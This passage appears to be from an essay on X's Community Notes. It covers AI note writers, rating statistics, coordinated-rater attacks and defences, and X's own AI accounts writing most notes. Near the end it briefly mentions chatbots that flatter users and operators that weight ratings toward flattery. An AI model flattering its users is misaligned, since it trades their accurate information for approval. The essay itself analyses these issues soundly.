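
Since September 2025, X has let developers connect AI note writers to Community Notes, where people rate the AI notes the same way they rate human ones. The AI writers produced 93 notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, eight of them were writing 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

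R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. AI notes took about 304 ratings for each one displayed, compared with 908 for human notes, so they made better use of raters' time. The main complaint about AI notes, given in about half of their "not helpful" ratings, was that the post didn't need correcting, for example because it was a joke.

AI has thus made it much easier to write notes, which are one part of this public good. It can't do the same for ratings, because the rule depends on real people with different views agreeing. Every extra draft takes some of their attention, and an operator that let AI rate the notes too would no longer know whether those people agreed.

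Writing notes isn't free for outsiders either. DiResta, who studies election rumours, built a note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), she describes the work as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". She explains that many government websites block bots and that X, where officials often publish corrections, charges for automated access to posts.

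### How well does the rule resist organised raters?

Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. In their baseline test, with 10,750 honest raters and 20,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. A similar share of the notes it published fell short of the standard, most of them only slightly.

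They then added raters who deliberately voted against helpful notes. When about 20% of raters targeted notes with one political slant, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes with that slant, while notes with the opposite slant were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. Saboteurs who attacked all helpful notes without coordinating needed to make up about 12% of raters.

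To guard against such people, the algorithm ignores raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This filter worked well while saboteurs were few, but once they made up about 12% of raters, they had shifted the verdicts enough that their ratings no longer looked unusual.

Five per cent of X's raters would be more than 50,000 people, but a smaller group can concentrate on a few notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on tweets they wanted to protect. Notes disappeared unusually often from 84 tweets by Conservative politicians and party accounts. Some of these notes might have disappeared anyway, and the group's objections were sometimes right. Nobody has established who ran the accounts.

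Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, a group that gets a poor note displayed by making it look as if opponents agree. They calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold. Their calculation covers only the core of the algorithm, not X's other safeguards, such as a check that recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also leaves out honest raters who might vote the note back down once it appeared. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes at X, which gave them access to the system but also an interest in showing that it can be protected.

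X has since added a defence that asks some contributors to rate particular notes, calculates a second score from those ratings alone, and holds a note back if the two scores differ too much. A group can't easily get its own members chosen as these raters. If X relied on a random 1% of raters, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts. But this defence can only hold notes back, so it doesn't help when a group votes down a good note, which seems to have happened in the UK.

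### Whom the filters silence

Other defences would make free riding worse. Selvam and colleagues note that stricter identity checks exclude honest volunteers, that tests to prove a user is human discourage people from rating, and that a higher threshold keeps more good notes from appearing. In the voluntary-contribution model, the first two defences raise the cost of contributing, c, for everyone, although they target only a few attackers.

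Filters can also exclude honest raters. One who disagrees with the final verdict 40% of the time fails the two-thirds test, and the algorithm ignores her ratings just as it would a saboteur's. If she belongs to a group whose knowledge or experience most raters lack, the system loses ratings that few others could provide.

X's algorithm places raters on a single scale, so the agreement rule protects a minority only if it forms one end of that scale. Selvam and colleagues defend using one dimension, arguing that with more, the algorithm might start to require agreement between, say, people who like humour and people who don't. But with only one, a note doesn't need the agreement of deaf users as a group, or of the few people who know a particular drug, and left-wing and right-wing raters can agree on a note about that drug when both are wrong.

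By contrast, either political side can block a note, even on a matter of fact. In June 2026, a false claim spread on X that the conservative candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral election had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. One post making the claim got 4.6 million views. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, but none gained enough agreement to appear (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*).

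X could lower the bar for notes on divisive posts, but ISD warns that people might trust Community Notes less if it covered these subjects more often. A rule strict enough to convince both sides will often produce no note when they disagree most. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping partisan notes off the site, but it leaves false claims uncorrected where corrections matter most.

### What if the operator is the captor?

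All these remedies assume that the operator wants to prevent capture. Critics can object that the operator is the party most likely to capture the system, because it can change the weights directly, without organising a campaign or evading a filter. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to favour whatever keeps people clicking, even if users would be better off with something else.

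Community Notes shows how influence can return to the operator. X set up the programme so that it would not make decisions about misinformation itself. But in September 2026, six AI accounts wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful, and DiResta's *Briefing* reported that X ran them. Unlike outside developers, X can use its own models and data for free. In June alone it produced about 240,000 drafts, of which raters found about 3,600 helpful. When X's accounts and another AI writer both proposed notes on the same post, X's came first 90% of the time.

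X's engineers reply that users still decide. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) write that users' requests and posts determine which posts the AI writers work on, and that human raters choose which notes appear. X has also published the AI writer's code. This is a good answer to the charge that X can publish whatever it likes, but a weaker one to the worry that X could leave some posts alone, because raters can't approve a note that nobody has written. People and outside AI writers can fill such gaps, and there is no evidence that X's accounts avoid any subject or favour a side. X dominates the supply of notes, but nobody has shown that it has captured the system in the sense of making other users worse off.

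A more general reply to the objection is that users can leave, though this restrains an operator only if they notice the harm and have somewhere to go. In Madsen and Shmaya's model, the threat of leaving limits what even a well-meaning operator can ask of people. But suppose an operator's choices cost each of a million users 1 cent a week, and moving to another service costs each of them $5 in time and trouble. Together they lose $10,000 a week, yet each would need almost ten years to recover the cost of moving. Users can also free ride on others who leave in protest, as they can on a data strike. And users who enjoy a chatbot's flattery don't want to leave.

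Outside audits don't depend on users noticing anything. Truong and colleagues, R Street and Indicator could check the system only because X publishes the algorithm and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This openness also helps people who want to manipulate the system, but Selvam and colleagues argue that the openness is worth keeping because it helps researchers find weaknesses first.

Even in this unusually open system, the public data did not show who ran the AI contributors. In May 2026, Indicator described them as hobbyists and researchers. R Street warned that a few unidentified AI operators might gain too much influence. Both could see how concentrated the writing had become, but neither could tell that X was behind most of it until the company published its own paper and code.

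Auditors of most other systems have far less information. Truong and colleagues had to test X's algorithm because Meta and TikTok don't give researchers access to theirs. Chatbot operators don't publish their users' ratings or how heavily they weight them, so an outsider who notices that a new version is more flattering can't tell why.
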